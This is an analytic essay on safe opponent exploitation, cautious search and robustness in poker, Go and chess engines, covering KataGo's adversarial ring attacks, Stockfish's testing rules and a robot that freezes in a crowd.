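Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth sign that loses to the other three. An opponent who plays it once gives away 1 point, which covers the most that always playing paper can lose in one game. If the opponent then goes back to playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, playing paper raises the balance by 1 half the time and lowers it by 1 a quarter of the time. The chance that the balance ever returns to zero is one half, so a single mistake can be enough to let the player exploit the opponent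 indefinitely.

Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, tested modified versions of these algorithms on two enlarged forms of Kuhn poker, a game with one card per player and one round of betting. One form had six cards instead of three, and the other had four bet sizes instead of one. Each match lasted 1,000 hands, and the agent always took the first seat, which is a disadvantage. The figures are average winnings per hand with a £1 ante.

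| Opponent | Six cards: fixed strategy / safe exploitation | Four bet sizes: fixed strategy / safe exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 0.141 / 0.270 | 0.239 / 0.583 |
| Close to equilibrium | −0.038 / −0.036 | −0.027 / −0.010 |
| Random for 100 hands, then a best response | −0.041 / −0.035 | −0.018 / 0.002 |
| Near-perfect equilibrium | −0.061 / −0.061 | −0.056 / −0.056 |

Safe exploitation roughly doubled the winnings against a random player but added very little against a nearly competent one in the six-card game. It also held up against an opponent that started badly and then switched to the best possible reply, the kind of opponent that makes exploitation dangerous. Jeary and Turrini did not report what an unrestricted best response would have won, so their results show how much safe exploitation adds to a fixed strategy but not how much the safety condition reduces winnings.

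In their six-card game, an agent that started from a cruder strategy had a weaker guarantee, with a worst case of −0.098 per hand instead of −0.061, but it won 0.481 from the random player instead of 0.270. Each hand adds more to the balance when measured against a lower guarantee, so the agent can take larger risks. Against the opponent that switched, it lost 0.047 per hand instead of 0.035. The pattern held less clearly with four bet sizes, where the crudest starting strategy did not win the most.

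### Re-solving the rest of a hand

A poker program cannot search from the current position alone, as a Go program can, because the right play depends on which cards the opponent would have reached this point with. Strong programs compute in advance a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then work out the rest of the hand in more detail during play.

Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain the danger with a coin game in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. Anna sees how a coin lands, but Ben does not. She can sell the coin, gaining $0.50 if it landed heads and losing $0.50 if it landed tails, or she can let Ben guess. She wins $1 if he guesses wrong and loses $1 if he guesses right. Ben's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time, which holds Anna to an average of zero.

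Suppose that in the blueprint Anna lets Ben guess on three quarters of her heads and half of her tails, so the coin is heads 60 percent of the time when he guesses. An unsafe re-solve treats that figure as fixed and has Ben guess heads every time, which earns him an average of $0.20 per guess if Anna plays that way. But she can instead sell every heads and let him guess on every tails, which earns her an average of $0.75. Against Ben's original, clumsy blueprint, she could have averaged only $0.50.

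In a safe re-solve, Ben's new strategy must not let Anna earn more by playing on than she could have earned against the blueprint, whichever side the coin shows. With this added constraint, re-solving can lower his exploitability but not raise it.

Brown and Sandholm measured the effect on exploitability in simplified versions of no-limit Texas hold'em. The blueprints sorted hands into groups, and those with fewer groups were rougher. Exploitability is given in thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand.

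| Game and number of groups | Blueprint | Unsafe | Basic safe | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop game, 200 | 88.7 | 14.7 | 60.2 | 10.2 |
| Small flop game, 30,000 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Large flop game, 200 | 283.7 | 65.6 | 179.6 | 49.3 |
| Large flop game, 30,000 | 41.4 | 396.8 | 23.1 | 9.8 |
| Turn game, 200 | 684.6 | 130.4 | 454.9 | 116.8 |
| Turn game, 20,000 | 345.5 | 79.3 | 251.8 | 72.6 |

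Unsafe search usually left the program much less exploitable than basic safe search did. In one case, though, it made a good blueprint almost ten times more exploitable. A developer who had tested only the other games would have concluded that the safety constraint was a waste.

The refined method gives up part of the strict guarantee. It replaces the blueprint's values with uncertain estimates of what the opponent would get if both sides played well. For example, the estimates might allow the opponent 1 with one hand and 10 with another. If one strategy holds the opponent to 0.99 and 9.99, and a second holds it to 1.01 and 0, the strict rule rejects the second because it exceeds the first limit by 0.01, although the estimate could easily be off by more than that. In the large flop game with 30,000 groups, allowing for this uncertainty cut exploitability from 30.1 to 10.5. This is the closest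 these poker experiments come to a search that allows for evaluator error, and it helped by loosening a constraint, not by avoiding uncertain situations.

Brown and Sandholm compared the methods by exploitability and did not play them against each other, so their tables don't show how much safe search weakens play. They used their techniques in Libratus, which beat four top human specialists by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands in January 2017. That result rules out a crippling loss of playing strength, but an unsafe version might have won by more or by less.

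In full no-limit hold'em, as in Go, researchers can only establish a minimum level of exploitability, by attacking the program. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that, under one such attack, older competition programs were four times as exploitable as folding every hand. The same attack lost heavily to DeepStack, a program that re-solves as it plays, so either DeepStack is much more robust or the attack was too simple. The older programs had still competed successfully against each other. Davis (2015), in a thesis on evaluating such strategies, notes extensive evidence that exploitability can correlate poorly with one-on-one results.

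### Setting the balance during search

Later methods try to exploit an opponent while re-solving. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) builds RNR into a search that looks only a limited distance ahead and uses a value function beyond that. It tests this in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game where exploitability can be computed exactly, against opponents trained only briefly by a learning algorithm.

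Under the rule, exploitability at p = 0.5 should not exceed the gain, and in practice it rarely reached a tenth of the gain. With a suitable p, the new search gained more than twice as much as the best possible equilibrium strategy and remained almost impossible to exploit. Safe Exploitation Search, a rival method from 2022, produced strategies so close to equilibrium that they hardly exploited anyone. The new search did worse against nearly optimal opponents, where exploitability sometimes rose above the gain. There was so little to win from these opponents that small errors in the value function could easily outweigh the gain.

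The search also tends to win less than full RNR, because its value function does not reflect the mistakes this opponent will make beyond the search horizon. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) addresses this problem. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that methods which balance the two aims do not always guarantee either safety or a profit, and it calls for protection against opponents who only pretend to be weak.

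Research on the subject continues. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) ties restricted responses to a confidence-based schedule, and *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) puts a budget on adaptation when the opponent changes. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) covers games with more than two players, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees nothing against opponents who depart from theirs. Exact measurement still requires tiny games. *StratFormer* (2026), which trains a network to recognize and exploit opponents, uses one with 936 distinct decision situations.

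### What carries over to Go and chess

Evaluation errors make a player exploitable in poker too. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) pits a fully rational player against one that looks a move or two ahead and relies on a noisy evaluation. In two small poker games, the rational player's winnings rose steadily as the noise increased. It knew exactly how its opponent would reason, which is more than a Go adversary knows, but the result supports the idea that a program becomes harder to exploit as its evaluations improve.

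In Go, too, a small loss of playing strength may be enough to gain much of the robustness. In hold'em, Johanson and colleagues could remove most of a best response's exploitability for a small loss of winnings, and the cautious driving policy of Rigter and colleagues also gained its first protection with little loss of performance. That is a reason to test light penalties in Go before heavy ones.

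The parameter p is loosely comparable to the share of self-play in Tseng and colleagues' adversarial training. Treating that share as p = 0.82 would allow up to 4.6 points of worst-case loss for each point gained in ordinary play. But the poker guarantee does not apply, because an RNR opponent always has the best possible reply, whereas their adversary was frozen during each round of defence.

The main difference from Go is that a poker player becomes exploitable by deliberately departing from equilibrium, and can return to it whenever the risk seems too high. KataGo is already designed to play as well as possible against any opponent, and its weakness comes from misjudging the position. It has no safer strategy to return to, and lowering p would change nothing. The constraint in safe re-solving doesn't apply directly to Go either, because it deals with hidden cards.

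Safe exploitation could even backfire in Go, because a program would have to use its own evaluator to estimate how much it had gained from the opponent's mistakes, and so how much it could risk. KataGo's evaluator usually rates the ring adversary's position as hopeless until shortly before the capture. The estimated gain would therefore be highest, and the program free to take its largest risks, just when it was about to lose the ring.

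## Whether cautious play becomes passive, predictable and exploitable

Caution might create new weaknesses. A program may give up ground to avoid complicated positions. An opponent who knows this can take more risks, and may be able to win repeated concessions by threatening a fight. There is plenty of evidence from Go programs about giving ground, but much less about responding to threats.

### Why Go programs give points away

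Go programs often play slack moves once they are winning, but caution is not the cause. A typical program maximizes its chance of winning, so a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. Suppose the final margin differs from the current lead by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 points. Giving up 2 points then has very different effects depending on the lead:

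| Current lead | Chance of winning | Fall in that chance from giving up 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 99.87% | 0.16 percentage points |
| 16 | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| 0 | 50% | 9.9 |
| −24 | 0.13% | 0.08 |

Around 2011, Go programs estimated these chances by finishing the game many times with fast, partly random moves. With 1,000 such playouts for a move, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points in a level game, well below the 9.9 at stake. For a program 24 points behind, the standard error is 0.12 percentage points, which is larger than the effect of a 2-point mistake. Baudiš (2011) blames this low signal-to-noise ratio for the unreasonable moves programs make when far ahead or behind. The problem is common in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with extra stones.

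A program that is far behind tends to pick the move its playouts overrate most, and a good opponent easily refutes that move. This is the optimizer's curse again, since errors decide the ranking when the estimates are nearly equal. A program that is far ahead gets into dangerous fights because they hardly change its estimated chances of winning. A strong human with a big lead would avoid such fights and defend the remaining weak points, so the program's slack play is more careless than cautious.

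Giving up points in a won game does no harm if the evaluation is right, but if it is wrong, those points might have made up for the error.

### Making the program play for more

In an even game, White usually gets 7.5 points, called komi, for moving second. One remedy is dynamic komi, in which the program searches as if komi were different, so that the game looks closer than it is.

Baudiš's program, Pachi, used several methods to adjust the komi. In handicap games, a simple method adjusts it by 7 points per handicap stone and reduces the adjustment to zero by about move 200. A more flexible method gives the opponent another imaginary point when the program's estimated chance of winning rises above 50 percent, and takes one back when it falls below 45 percent. A winning program therefore searches as if it were level or slightly behind.

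In even games against an unadjusted copy of itself, Pachi with the flexible version won 54.2 percent at 3.6 minutes per game and 59.4 percent at 20 minutes, gains of about 29 and 66 Elo. But tests against a copy often exaggerate improvements. Against GNU Go, an older type of program, Pachi's win rate rose only from 27.3 to 29.0 percent, which is within the margin of error. Another version, which set the komi from the expected score, won only 46 percent against the unadjusted copy, so making the game look close does not always help. The benefit was clearer in handicap games, where the simple version helped when Pachi received stones and the flexible one also helped when Pachi gave them.

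KataGo rewards points directly. Its developer, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, added a score term to the objective:

utility = result + c × (2/π) × arctan((margin − m) / b)

The result is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, b is the width of the board, and m is the final margin that the network predicts when the search begins. Wu set c first to 0.5 and later to 0.4. With c = 0.4 on a full-size board, an extra point near m is worth about 0.7 percentage points of winning chance. A program in a won game therefore still benefits from keeping its points. In a closer game, however, it would give up 3 percentage points of winning chance to gain 5 points on the board.

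The curve flattens in both directions, so a small chance of a huge gain or loss has little influence. If the program valued every point of the margin equally, a slim chance of an enormous win could outweigh a likely win by half a point. Wu added the term to improve handicap play and make KataGo more useful for studying games, but did not report its effect on playing strength. In their final training runs, Tseng and colleagues attacked versions of KataGo that used similar score terms, so rewarding points did not prevent the ring attack.

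### When safe play loses the game

A losing program sometimes has to accept a lower average score for a chance to win. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, an online discussion of how to interpret KataGo's score estimates, KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, describes a program that is 4 points behind near the end of a game. A quiet move would certainly lose by about 4 points. A complicated move loses by 20 on average but occasionally wins, so the program plays it.

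A cautious program may choose certain defeat over a small chance of winning. Suppose a complicated move wins 5 percent of the time and has an uncertainty of 0.08, while a quiet move never wins and has no uncertainty. With k = 1, the complicated move scores 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03 and the quiet move scores 0, so the program plays the quiet move. An agent that maximizes CVaR may be indifferent between the two, since both can score zero.

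This is passivity that loses games, but a designer can avoid it by making the penalty proportional to the value:

score = value × (1 − k × uncertainty)

The complicated move now scores 0.046 and the quiet one still scores 0. As long as k × uncertainty stays below 1, the program never ranks a hopeless move above one with some chance.

KataGo has a setting that adapts its style to the opponent's relative strength. In some of its training games, one side searches up to eight times as much as the other, and both sides have this information. The side with less search learns to prefer simple positions, where shallow search does less harm. The side with more search learns to prefer positions where its opponent is likely to make mistakes. By default, KataGo plays as the weaker side when it receives handicap stones. Its sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, describes the adjustment as greatly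 improving handicap strength but gives no figure.

*KataGo new run*, a forum discussion of KataGo's handicap style, suggests that the program plays solid moves, avoids unnecessary fights and perhaps gives up small advantages that it could keep only by playing sharply. This closely resembles the passivity critics describe. The style makes sense against an opponent who can read further ahead, but against an equal opponent it gives away part of the lead for little in return.

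### The adversary that opens by passing

A fixed safety rule can also give an adversary an opening. KataGo's conservativePass setting, which is on by default, stops the program from assuming that its own pass will end the game, even when passing would win immediately. The setting exists because some Go servers score games differently, so a pass that wins under one set of rules may lose under another.

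Tseng and colleagues trained two adversaries that beat v9, the hardened KataGo, only when v9 searched little. One of them passes on its first few moves. If it does this as Black, v9 could pass in reply and win at once because of komi. With conservativePass on, v9 plays on instead, and the adversary can carry out a ring attack. With the setting off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black.

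This adversary could win as Black only with the safeguard setting on, but turning it off would probably not have made v9 safe. Tseng and colleagues think they would probably have found another ring attack if they had trained with the setting off. Earlier experience supports them, since Wang and colleagues found the ring attack only after blocking a weaker trick that relied on passing.

A penalty for uncertainty would not have caused the same problem. Passing in reply was a certain win under the rules in these games, so a cautious search would have favored it. The fixed rule applied no matter how much v9 could have gained by breaking it.

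### Winning concessions with threats

An opponent may be able to exploit an uncertainty penalty by triggering it deliberately. Suppose an opponent threatens to start a complicated fight unless the program gives up 2 points. Resisting would leave the program's true chances unchanged, but the penalty for the extra uncertainty would lower the program's score for resisting by 0.05. The program therefore concedes whenever giving up 2 points lowers its winning chance by less than 5 percentage points.

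On the curve used for the table, a program that is 16 points ahead would give in to the first three threats, and its lead would shrink to 10 points. Each concession would look better than a fight, but together they would lower its chance of winning by 8.3 percentage points, from 97.7 to 89.4 percent. It would resist the fourth threat because conceding again would lower that chance by another 5.3 percentage points.

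If the penalty for fighting were 0.10, the program would never resist, because no 2-point concession on this curve lowers its winning chance by that much. An opponent with enough threats could take the whole lead and then win the game. At half this penalty, the loss was limited. Because a program that resists at one level of caution may keep conceding at the next, there is reason to test several levels.

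The example makes threats unrealistically easy to create. In a real game, an opponent runs out of them, and many threats also weaken the player who makes them. A deep enough search would find the next threat and count the combined damage from giving in to both. The danger is greatest when the threats are spread over more moves than the search can cover.

None of the attacks on KataGo tests this directly, because its search did not penalize uncertain positions. The closest case is the other adversary that beat v9 only at low visit counts. It gets v9 to build a ring held together partly by bamboo joints, a formation a player can normally keep connected whatever the opponent does. Then it threatens to cut one of the joints. v9 makes the usual safe reply of connecting, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. v9 should instead have captured one of the many adversary stones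 it could have taken immediately.

This shows that a threat can provoke a reply that is normally safe but loses the game. However, the mistake came from misjudging the position, not from preferring certainty, and deeper search usually avoided it.

### Risk aversion in bargaining

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that when one person in a two-person negotiation becomes more risk-averse, the other does at least as well as before, and often better. In their setting, the two can agree on one of several outcomes, none of which involves chance, and each gets a fixed fallback if they fail to agree. Both maximize expected utility and know each other's preferences. The theorem covers several standard rules for predicting the agreement, including Nash's, which selects the outcome with the highest product of the two players' gains over their fallbacks.

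Suppose two people are dividing £100 and get nothing if they disagree. If both value money in proportion to its amount, Nash's rule gives each £50. If one instead values money by its square root, which makes that person risk-averse, the rule gives that person about £33 and the other about £67. The risk-averse person gains relatively little from holding out for a larger share and has much to lose if the talks fail.

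The result depends on the agreements being free of risk. Roth and Rothblum showed in 1982 that risk aversion can help a bargainer when an agreement might leave them worse off than the fallback, because the other side then has to offer more to make the risk acceptable.

The analogy with Go fails more basically because bargaining requires an outcome that both sides prefer to disagreement, whereas in a zero-sum game anything one player gains, the other loses. The players also cannot make binding agreements, so an opponent can accept a concession and start the fight anyway, unless the concession has removed the weakness that made the fight possible.

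Risk aversion in the economists' sense has no meaning in a game that ends only in a win or a loss, because a player who prefers winning wants the highest chance of winning, however much it dislikes losing. The program in the threat example conceded because its penalty made its position look worse than it was. An opponent can exploit this much as it would exploit a timid negotiator, but the size of the gain does not follow from the theorem.

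The bargaining analogy works better in chess, where players can offer draws. Suppose a cautious player has a 65 percent chance of winning a sharp position and a 35 percent chance of losing. If it values a draw at 0.7 of a win, it accepts a draw offer. Its average score falls from 0.65 to 0.50, and the opponent's rises from 0.35 to 0.50. This is real bargaining because both players prefer the draw by their own standards. Contempt, which lowers the value of a draw, would make the player refuse.

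### When it matters that an opponent can predict the program

Predictability is a weakness when players move at the same time, as in rock-paper-scissors. It is also a weakness when information is hidden, which is why Ben has to vary his guesses in the coin game described earlier.

A cautious player can be unpredictable even in these games, because a player who wants the best guaranteed average randomizes. A search becomes predictable when it scores each move separately and always plays the highest-scoring one, because it cannot find the benefit of mixing moves.

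In Go and chess, nothing is hidden and the players take turns, so a perfect player could publish its strategy in advance and still get at least the value of the game. Predictability matters only because real programs make mistakes. If a program always replies in the same way, an opponent who has beaten it once can replay the winning moves. A program that plays thousands of games online also faces people who share what they find, and Go players discovered new versions of the ring attack this way.

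The attacks on KataGo rely partly on predicting its replies, which the adversary does using KataGo's own network. Exact prediction can help when KataGo searches almost too deeply for an attack to work. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website for this research, reports that the early passing trick won 87.8 percent of games against KataGo at 8 visits, about the deepest search it could beat, when the adversary could simulate its victim perfectly.

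A little randomness in choosing moves does not reliably protect a program. In Tseng and colleagues' final training runs, the adversaries beat KataGo even though it chose its moves partly at random. If one move had 60 percent of the weight and another 40, KataGo would have played the first about 69 percent of the time at the start of a game and 98 percent later. Human experts can also carry out several of these attacks, which suggests an attacker only needs to know roughly how the program behaves.

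Caution could give the opponent another habit to exploit. An opponent who expects the program to avoid fights can leave a weakness undefended and use the move elsewhere. Suppose attacking the weakness has a value of 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.20, and a quiet move has a value of 0.58 with an uncertainty of 0.03. With k = 1 the scores are 0.50 and 0.55, so the program plays the quiet move and gives up 0.12 in value. Choosing randomly among several quiet moves would make the exact move harder to guess, but the program still wouldn't attack the weakness. Pedestrians could take similar advantage of a driverless car that always gives way.

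### Whether caution leaves less to attack

A cautious program may also give an adversary fewer opportunities. The ring attack works only if KataGo builds the ring. A program that recognized such shapes as doubtful could avoid them early, when it would give up little by doing so.

KataGo's training games with unequal search provide some indirect support. The side that searches less learns to prefer simple positions because it makes fewer mistakes in them. An adversary resembles an opponent with more search in that it handles a particular kind of position better than its victim does. But by default, KataGo adjusts its style only when there is a handicap or an altered komi, so it does not adjust to an apparently weak adversary in an even game.

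Adversarial training may have reduced the number of available attacks in a similar way. The adversary that beat KataGo's December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training on earlier ring attacks had left fewer weaknesses, so the adversary needed a more specialized attack. When KataGo's developer added this attack to the training data, the adversary's win rate fell faster than the original adversary's had after the first patch. Before then, however, this one attack had been enough for the adversary to win most of its games.

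A program can avoid complicated positions and still run into its blind spots. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was close to 100% in many games it lost to the ring attack. A program that avoids only the fights it rates as uncertain could steer away from an ordinary battle it would have handled well and into a quiet position with a ring.

### How to test for it

A quick preliminary test would make KataGo play as the weaker side in even games and run the existing ring attacks against it. If the attacks still win as often, this kind of caution offers little protection. If they fail, that may be only because KataGo's style has changed, so the test would need new adversaries.

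A fuller test would build on the experiment outlined earlier, which trains new adversaries against cautious and neutral versions of the same program:

1. Take the network for both versions from a single training run. KataGo's developer has noticed that separate runs differ slightly in how aggressively they play, which would confuse the comparison.
2. Reward some adversaries for winning and others for gaining points after a threat, since an adversary trained only to win may never look for small concessions.
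3. Identify the threats with a strong program from another family. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2023), in *The cost of passing*, measure the urgency of a move by how many points a player would lose by passing instead. An opponent's move could count as a threat if it raises this cost sharply.
4. After each threat, measure how much the program's reply loses compared with the best reply, both in points and in winning chances. Do the same in quiet positions with similar leads.
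5. Play each adversary against the program it did not train on.

For this test, the number of points needed to make the game even is a better measure than the expected margin, which would make a sensible gamble look like a huge concession. In the developer's example, a program's expected margin is −20 because it plans to gamble, although 4 extra points would make the game even.

The neutral program also gives away points when it is ahead, so only the cautious program's extra concessions count against it. These are harmless unless they reduce its winning chances. If they do, and the losses are concentrated after threats, the opponent has found a way to exploit the penalty. With win rates near 50 percent, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 1,600 games per program.

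The final step helps separate the effects of caution from those of a faulty evaluator. An adversary that beats both programs has probably found an error in the network they share. If it beats only the cautious program, the penalty is a likely cause, but the neutral program may have an equally serious weakness of its own. The adversaries trained against the neutral program would show whether it does. Tseng and colleagues did not make this check when they turned off conservativePass.

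## Which cautious features game engines and self-driving cars have kept

Developers of released systems often have to choose between better average results and better handling of rare or strange situations. Many of their choices are public, so we can see which safeguards they keep when a system also has to perform well. The developers of Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, reject almost any change that lowers its rating. KataGo has several guards against odd play, most of which have no effect in a normal game. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, had a reputation for overly polite cars and has now made them more assertive.

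### How Stockfish accepts a change

Stockfish's testing system, Fishtest, plays a version of the engine with each proposed change against the current version on volunteers' computers. The two versions play each opening twice, swapping colours, so a one-sided opening favours neither. Fishtest compares two hypotheses, for instance that the change gains nothing and that it gains 2 rating points, and stops when the results favour one strongly enough. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* sets out the statistics of this sequential test. A change must pass the test with short games and then again with longer ones, as Stockfish's *Creating my first test* explains.

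In a worked example from *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide to the method, the new version won 1,197 games, lost 1,030 and drew 1,959, a lead of about 14 Elo. The hypotheses were gains of 0 and 5 Elo. Under the stopping limits, a useless change would pass about 5 percent of the time, and a real 5-Elo gain would be rejected about 10 percent of the time. Stockfish's developers usually look for gains much smaller than 14 Elo. Gary Linscott, who created Fishtest, wrote in *sprt and margin of error* that its settings are optimized for measuring small improvements.

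The short test of a change meant to add strength usually compares the hypotheses of a 0-point gain and a 2-point gain. A simplification or a bug fix only has to avoid doing harm, so its hypotheses are usually −1.75 and 0.25. These points are normalized Elo, which measures an advantage relative to how much results vary from game to game. If half of all games are draws, one ordinary Elo point is about 1.4 normalized points.

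Suppose a fix for a rare kind of position turns a loss into a win in one game out of 5,000. That adds 0.14 Elo, which would take about 12 million games to confirm. The fix may also slow the engine, because it has to check for the rare position everywhere. If doubling the speed adds 60 Elo, a 1 percent slowdown loses about 0.9 Elo. The table gives the chance of passing one stage, assuming error rates of 5 percent.

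| Effect on speed | Net effect in ordinary Elo | Chance of passing as a gain | Chance of passing as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | 9% | 94% |
| 1% slower | −0.7 | under 1% | 30% |
| 3% slower | −2.5 | under 1% | under 1% |

A fix for a rare position can get into Stockfish if it doesn't slow the engine and the developers test it as a bug fix. A fix that slows the engine even slightly will probably be rejected, however badly the engine misjudges the position. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* calls quality control "very stringent" and says that patches that lose strength are very unlikely to get in.

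Fishtest also tests each patch against the previous version of Stockfish, which does not target the engine's blind spots. A patch that completely protected Stockfish against an adversary could therefore show no gain.

### Pruning and the Crystal fork

Chess engines save time by pruning, which means abandoning lines that look unpromising. In null-move pruning, the engine skips the turn of the side to move and runs a shallower search. If that side still stands well, the engine stops searching the line, on the assumption that a real move would be at least as good as passing. That assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move is worse than passing.

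Stockfish has kept two guards against the errors null-move pruning makes in zugzwang, where having to move is a disadvantage. It turns the pruning off when the side to move has only a king and pawns, because zugzwang is most common there, and in deep searches it verifies the result with a second search. The guards take little time because they run in only a small share of positions. They don't catch every case, and other forms of pruning can still make the engine miss a winning line that starts with an unlikely sacrifice.

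The Chessprogramming wiki's *Crystal* entry describes Crystal as a modified version of Stockfish that focuses on solving problems and fixes rare oversights caused by overly aggressive pruning. Crystal also detects fortresses, positions in which the side with less material cannot lose because its opponent has no way to break through. An ordinary engine may keep reporting a large advantage in these drawn positions. Crystal's author, Joseph Ellis, posting as jhellis3 (2020), announced a small change to the fortress code in *Crystal Update*. A user there recommended the engine to people looking for the "truth" in a position.

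It is unclear how much rating Crystal gives up for this, if any, because a fork can contain both fixes that failed Stockfish's tests and fixes that nobody submitted. A match between Crystal and the version of Stockfish it came from, at equal time per move, would measure the difference. The fork does show that some users want an engine that gets strange positions right, and that they had to get it from outside the main project.

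### Contempt and the rule of no regression

Contempt, the setting that makes an engine avoid draws, encourages risk rather than caution. Its history in Stockfish is still useful because the developers kept it for years without requiring it to gain rating in their own tests. According to Next Chess Move (2012), a site that plays matches with Stockfish's development versions, the first attempt gave a negative score to draws by repetition or under the fifty-move rule. By January 2018, the default contempt was 0.2 pawns. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326* (2018), the aim was to keep the tension when the engine is very slightly behind.

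Later that year the developers raised contempt to 24. The note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20181119-0847* (2018) recommends the highest contempt that does not make the engine play worse against a version with zero contempt. The aim was to top the rating lists, which include many weaker engines, and to get more interesting games.

A developer could set an uncertainty penalty in the same way, by raising k to the highest value at which the engine still scores about evenly against an ordinary copy (k = 0). That would give some protection with almost no measured loss of strength. Testing every new value against the ordinary copy, as the contempt rule does, rather than against the previous value, prevents small accepted losses from adding up unnoticed.

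Stockfish removed the contempt option in June 2021. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058* (2021) describes the result as equivalent to zero contempt, keeping only the part that adjusts during the search. By then Stockfish used a neural network for most evaluations. In the forum thread *Stockfish no longer has contempt* (2021), one participant argued that Stockfish's approach to contempt was incompatible with the network, and another saw no reason it had to be. Either way, a setting tuned for one evaluator needs retesting when the evaluator changes, and the same would apply to a penalty on uncertainty.

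### KataGo's guards against odd play

KataGo's developer has written a number of special rules for situations that its network or search handles badly. These are the defaults for ordinary play, mostly from *gtp_example.cfg*:

| Guard | Problem it addresses | Default in play |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-mirror logic | The opponent copies each move on the opposite side of the board | On |
| Passing safeguards | The search mishandles passes that might end the game | On |
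| Avoiding the "flying dagger" | Some networks misjudge one very complicated opening sequence | Off |
| Avoiding moves from past games | The program repeats itself from game to game | Off |
| Wider search of the first move | The search ignores plausible alternatives | Off |
| Evaluation cache | The search forgets a surprising move it found deeper in a line | Off |

Lower confidence bounds (LCB) and uncertainty weighting are also enabled, but they make the program stronger, so we can't infer from them how much strength the developer would give up for robustness.

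Mirror play is a nuisance in Go because if White copies every move through the centre of the board, the position stays symmetrical and White wins on komi. In *Mirror Go as white*, the developer explains that KataGo's defence slightly biases its normal play towards breaking the symmetry, and does so much more strongly when Black is copying with komi reversed. The defence is off in analysis because it distorts the reported winning chances. It responds only to copying, so it should barely weaken KataGo in ordinary games.

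The passing safeguards are similarly narrow. A new one, on by default since April 2025, makes the search examine both passing and playing on when a pass would end the game, if the search has enough visits. This takes some computation, but only when a mistake about passing could decide the game, according to KataGo's *New Training Data Gen, Metal Support, Many Bugfixes* (2025).

KataGo's developer treats broader measures differently. *Widening Leela Zero's search* (2019) describes a Go player's modification to Leela Zero that spread its visits over more first moves, which could reveal a good move the program normally missed. The developer offered to add the feature to KataGo for analysis only, since it "would of course weaken playing strength" if used generally. KataGo later made a wider search the default in analysis (*New Neural Net Architecture!*), but its playing mode still doesn't use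 one.

He also doubted that the idea would fix blind spots. The missed move is often several moves deep, so a program would have to search widely at every level to find it. The player who proposed the feature agreed, and expected such a search to fix some blind spots but cause different mistakes. Any cautious search that looks at more moves when it is uncertain has this problem.

The evaluation cache also helps with blind spots. When a user steps forward through a line and KataGo finds a move it had missed, the cache makes it much more likely to find the same tactic after the user steps back. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) dates this experimental feature to October 2025 and describes it as not enabled by default "yet", which suggests that the developer wants to test it more before making it standard.

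Some special rules are only stopgaps. In March 2020, KataGo gained an option to avoid the flying dagger sequence, because its networks might play it poorly. KataGo's release notes, *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)*, add that the option also led to more varied openings against certain programs. The developer then trained new networks to understand the sequence, starting 5 to 10 percent of their self-play games from human and other outside positions or giving hints about unexpected good moves.

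KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* warns that these networks "may even be slightly weaker" in matches based purely on self-play, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that rarely occur there. The developer hoped they would cope better with new positions and other opponents, so he released them as an experimental alternative to the standard networks. The release is the clearest sign that he would accept a slight loss of strength in a network that users could choose, but he gave no figure for how much he would accept in the main one. His adversarial training was similarly light, whereas Tseng and colleagues, who put robustness first, accepted a larger loss.

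By default, KataGo's example configuration cuts the search by up to 60 percent when the engine's estimated chance of winning is close to 100 percent, so that human opponents don't have to wait. The estimate is usually that high during a ring attack, so this setting makes KataGo an easier target than suggested by the attack experiments, which used fixed visit counts.

### Training filters out rare positions too

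Training can steer a network away from a safeguard before any developer considers it. Posting in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer says he suspects the network counts a group's liberties, the empty points next to its stones, by adding up those in each small neighbourhood and passing the total along the chain of stones. This works on a chain with branches, but on a large ring the count can travel all the way round, so the network counts the same liberties again.

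A correct method would use more of the network's capacity. The developer estimates that large rings in danger occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, so learning the correct method was presumably "not worth it". Turning every one of those games from a loss into a win would gain only about 0.7 Elo. Within two months after he added ring positions to the training games, the network's predictions in many of these positions had shifted dramatically.

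He was over 70 percent confident in this general explanation. Tseng and colleagues later beat a transformer with the same kind of attack, which is evidence against the part about small neighbourhoods but not the part about rarity. Tests on other Go programs support the part about rarity. The developer tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, which were trained separately from KataGo, and all three badly misjudged the rings.

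### Robots that stop and people who push in

In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described a well-known failure of cautious planning, in which a robot freezes in a crowd because every path looks unsafe. The planner predicts where each person will go, allows for error in those predictions, and rules out any path that might lead to a collision.

Suppose three pedestrians are spread across a corridor 10 metres wide. The error in each predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres after one second, and this grows by 0.3 metres every second. If the robot stays two standard deviations away on either side, each pedestrian blocks 1.2 metres after one second and 4.8 metres after four. At four seconds the three together block up to 14.4 metres, which is more than the width of the corridor, so the robot stops.

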